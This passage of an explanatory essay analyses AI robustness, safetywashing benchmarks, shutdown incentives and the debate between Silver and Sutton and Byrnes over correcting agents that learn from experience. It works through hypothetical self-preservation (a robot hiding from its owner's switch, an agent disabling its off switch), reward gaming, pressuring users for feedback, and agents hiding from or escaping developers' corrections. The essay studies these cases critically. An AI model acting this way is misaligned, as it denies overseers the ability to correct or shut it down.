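Suppose that making a robot more robust adds 1 unit of benefit if it has the right goal and 20 units of harm if it has a wrong one. If p is the probability that the goal is right, the average effect is:

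p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20

This is positive only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. At 90%, the designer loses 1.1 units on average by improving the robot.

The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends only on their ratio. If the owner can step in early enough to cut the harm from 20 units to 2, robustness does more good than harm on average when the agent is more than about 67% likely to have the right goal. A robot vacuum cleaner with a slightly wrong goal may do very little harm. The calculation matters most for agents that can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

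It also assumes that every mechanism makes the agent better at achieving its goal, which isn't true of caution. A robot that stops when it meets something unfamiliar may leave the laptop alone even though it has the wrong goal. If stopping loses 0.2 units of value when the goal is right and prevents 5 units of harm when it is wrong, stopping is better on average once a wrong goal is more than about 4% likely. A designer who doubts the agent's goal therefore has reason to add caution before adding skill. But caution only helps if the agent recognizes that the situation is unfamiliar, and the CoinRun agent ran past misplaced coins without hesitating.

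### Capability under another name?

A company that sells household robots will try to make them reliable on waxed floors even without safety research, because customers don't buy robots that drop plates. Ren and colleagues worry about general improvements in capability being presented as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They give robustness to distribution shift as an example of research that may be hard to separate from capability, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on what wouldn't improve by default.

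They tested the worry on language models. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen general benchmarks into one capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test that people have used to measure alignment, had a correlation of 79% with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between the capability benchmarks themselves. Fixed tests of resistance to adversaries also tracked capability closely. Tests in which the attacker adapts to the model tracked it much less closely, as did measures of calibration.

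One reply is that a safe agent needs robust goals as well as robust skills, even if current tests can't tell them apart. Ren and colleagues list this among the intuitive arguments they consider unreliable, and conclude that many such distinctions make no difference to what the benchmarks measure. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but the distinction can be measured in CoinRun, where the same agent kept its skill but missed the coin.

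The correlations also describe how models change as they become more capable, so they don't show what a particular method does to a particular model. Newer cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, but improving the brakes is still different work from improving the engine. To find out what a method contributes to safety, someone has to test it while holding the model's capability fixed.

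The equivalent test for agents compares harm at equal capability. An experimenter could train plain robots for different lengths of time and record how many chores each completes in unfamiliar homes and how many things it breaks. Suppose a plain robot that completes 70% of its chores breaks 9 things per 1,000 chores, and one that completes 80% breaks 6. If a robot with a fear system completes 80% and breaks 6, the fear system has made it more capable but no safer than an equally capable plain robot. If it completes 80% and breaks 3, the fear system has halved the harm at equal capability. If it completes 70% and breaks 6, it is also safer than its plain equivalent, which breaks 9, even though it breaks as many things as the plain robot that completes 80%.

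The homes should include laptops on tables, and in some trials a person should ask for something harmful. Otherwise the count will include accidents but not wrong goals or misuse.

Some existing results come close to this comparison. The reward for honest confidence greatly improved a language model's calibration on the kind of question it had trained on, while its accuracy on those questions barely changed, so a property relevant to safety improved without much gain in capability. Domain randomisation gave the opposite result in the drawer-opening task, where the robot arm performed almost perfectly but overstrained its joints in every episode.

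Mineault and colleagues share much of Ren and colleagues' standard. They say they prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. Applying that standard to the mechanisms borrowed from animals would require experiments that hold capability constant, which few existing experiments do.

### Staying intact and being switched off

The British government's AI Security Institute describes alignment research as the study of how to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still in control (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Cognitive science is among the fields the institute funds. But something animals do very well could make oversight harder.

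Mahajan and Seymour count self-preservation, along with safe exploration, as part of learning safely. Self-preservation here means the ability to detect, represent and respond to internal threats, such as an injury in an animal or a failing component in a robot. This can protect people too, since a robot that ignores a worn shoulder bearing may drop a hot dish on someone.

An agent that learns to avoid injury may also learn to avoid being switched off. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that a major injury may belong in an animal's model of its body and surroundings instead of in its reward. On this view, any penalty for the injury approximates the long-term effect of being in states where the animal can no longer obtain rewards. Mahajan and Seymour don't discuss shutdown, but being switched off also leaves an agent unable to obtain rewards.

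Suppose the household robot expects a reward of 1 a day and has a discount factor of 0.99 per day. Running forever is worth 100, and being switched off is worth 0. If hiding behind the sofa until the owner gives up reduces that 100 by 2, the robot still does better by hiding. It will do so without being given a need to survive, as long as it maximises its return over a long period, can predict what the switch does and can plan. Adding a reward for staying intact would strengthen its incentive to hide.

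If the robot expects a reward of 100 from staying on, a designer could try to cancel its motive to avoid shutdown by giving it 100 when someone switches it off. But if the shutdown reward is 110, the robot gains by pressing its own switch, and if it is 90, the robot will still give up as much as 10 in reward to avoid its owner. The right amount also changes whenever the robot's expected future reward changes. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed proposals of this kind in 2015 and found none that met all their requirements.

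In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach that uses the robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that its owner wants the table cleared, which would be worth 3, and thinks there's a 40% chance that clearing it would be a mistake worth −10. Clearing the table is worth −2.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for an owner who will stop the robot if it is wrong is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the robot has a reason to leave the owner in control of its off switch.

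The robot loses that reason to leave its off switch working if it becomes certain of what its owner wants. If it also thinks that the owner sometimes stops it by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. This approach needs an agent that stays uncertain about its goal, which is different from being uncertain whether its actions will succeed.

A more modest option is to give a robot fault detection without rewarding it for staying in service. A robot that notices a worn bearing can report it and stop. This gives the people nearby most of the benefit without adding to whatever motive the robot already has to keep running.

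### Can people correct an agent that keeps learning?

An agent that never stops learning could in principle adapt to any shift and have its goal corrected while it learns. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the most capable future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would choose and weight these measurements, and the user's satisfaction would be used to adjust the network.

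They claim three safety benefits. First, such an agent could adapt to broken hardware or social change, and notice that its behaviour is upsetting people. Second, people could correct a bad reward step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips would change course at signs of human concern, well before it used up the Earth's resources. Third, real-world experiments take time, which may slow any AI self-improvement.

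Silver and Sutton do not guarantee perfect alignment, and they also acknowledge that learning from experience increases some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. He works on aligning such agents and thinks the plan for steering them will fail. An agent that earns reward for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Using the user's satisfaction to choose between reward functions doesn't help, he argues, if every one has a dangerous loophole.

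Byrnes's other main argument is that an agent that plans well enough will treat its developers' attempts to correct it as another obstacle and prepare for them, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Today, when an agent misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works and will keep working for a while.

He adds that agents choose plans using learned values, which the actual reward corrects only afterwards. If an agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, that correction comes too late. As an example of learned values overriding reward, he notes that many people avoid an addictive drug although taking it would be pleasant, and that some people with an addiction take medicine that changes how the drug affects them. This is admirable in a person, but similar behavior in an agent would alarm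 someone relying on the reward to control it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether mistakes will stay correctable. Trial and error works well as long as people can see each mistake and undo it. If each round of correction carries a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is about 37%. Silver and Sutton give no reason to think the chance of such a mistake is close to zero for very capable agents. Byrnes gives a reason to think it rises with the agent's ability to plan, but he has no experiment that measures it.

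Byrnes is also more certain than his arguments justify. He says that without new techniques, such an agent would almost certainly be pretending if it seemed nice. His examples show that many plausible rewards have loopholes, not that all of them do. But Silver and Sutton's proposal is only a sketch, and Byrnes quotes Silver saying in a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found an AI lab, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*).

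A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable agents. If so, building those agents would also produce some of the tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that the dishonesty of early-2025 models was a minor training problem that companies would probably fix very soon without new ideas. The attack on Hugging Face about 15 months later, apparently an attempt to learn how a scorer worked, suggests that he was too optimistic.

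He does count language models' friendliness as some evidence in their favour, because they inherit habits from human text. Agents that learn mainly from experience wouldn't have that advantage. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that their reward functions would be written in code instead of ordinary language, and that open-ended learning would bring further alignment problems.

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, and he looks for it in the brain. Most people care about others partly because of something innate in the brain's reward system, and an engineer who understood it might be able to build a reward that makes an agent value kindness for its own sake. A roadmap by Mineault and colleagues lists a related project, inferring the brain's own loss and reward functions, under specification rather than robustness. Byrnes says he has no answer yet, and the roadmap describes many of its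 proposals as embryonic.
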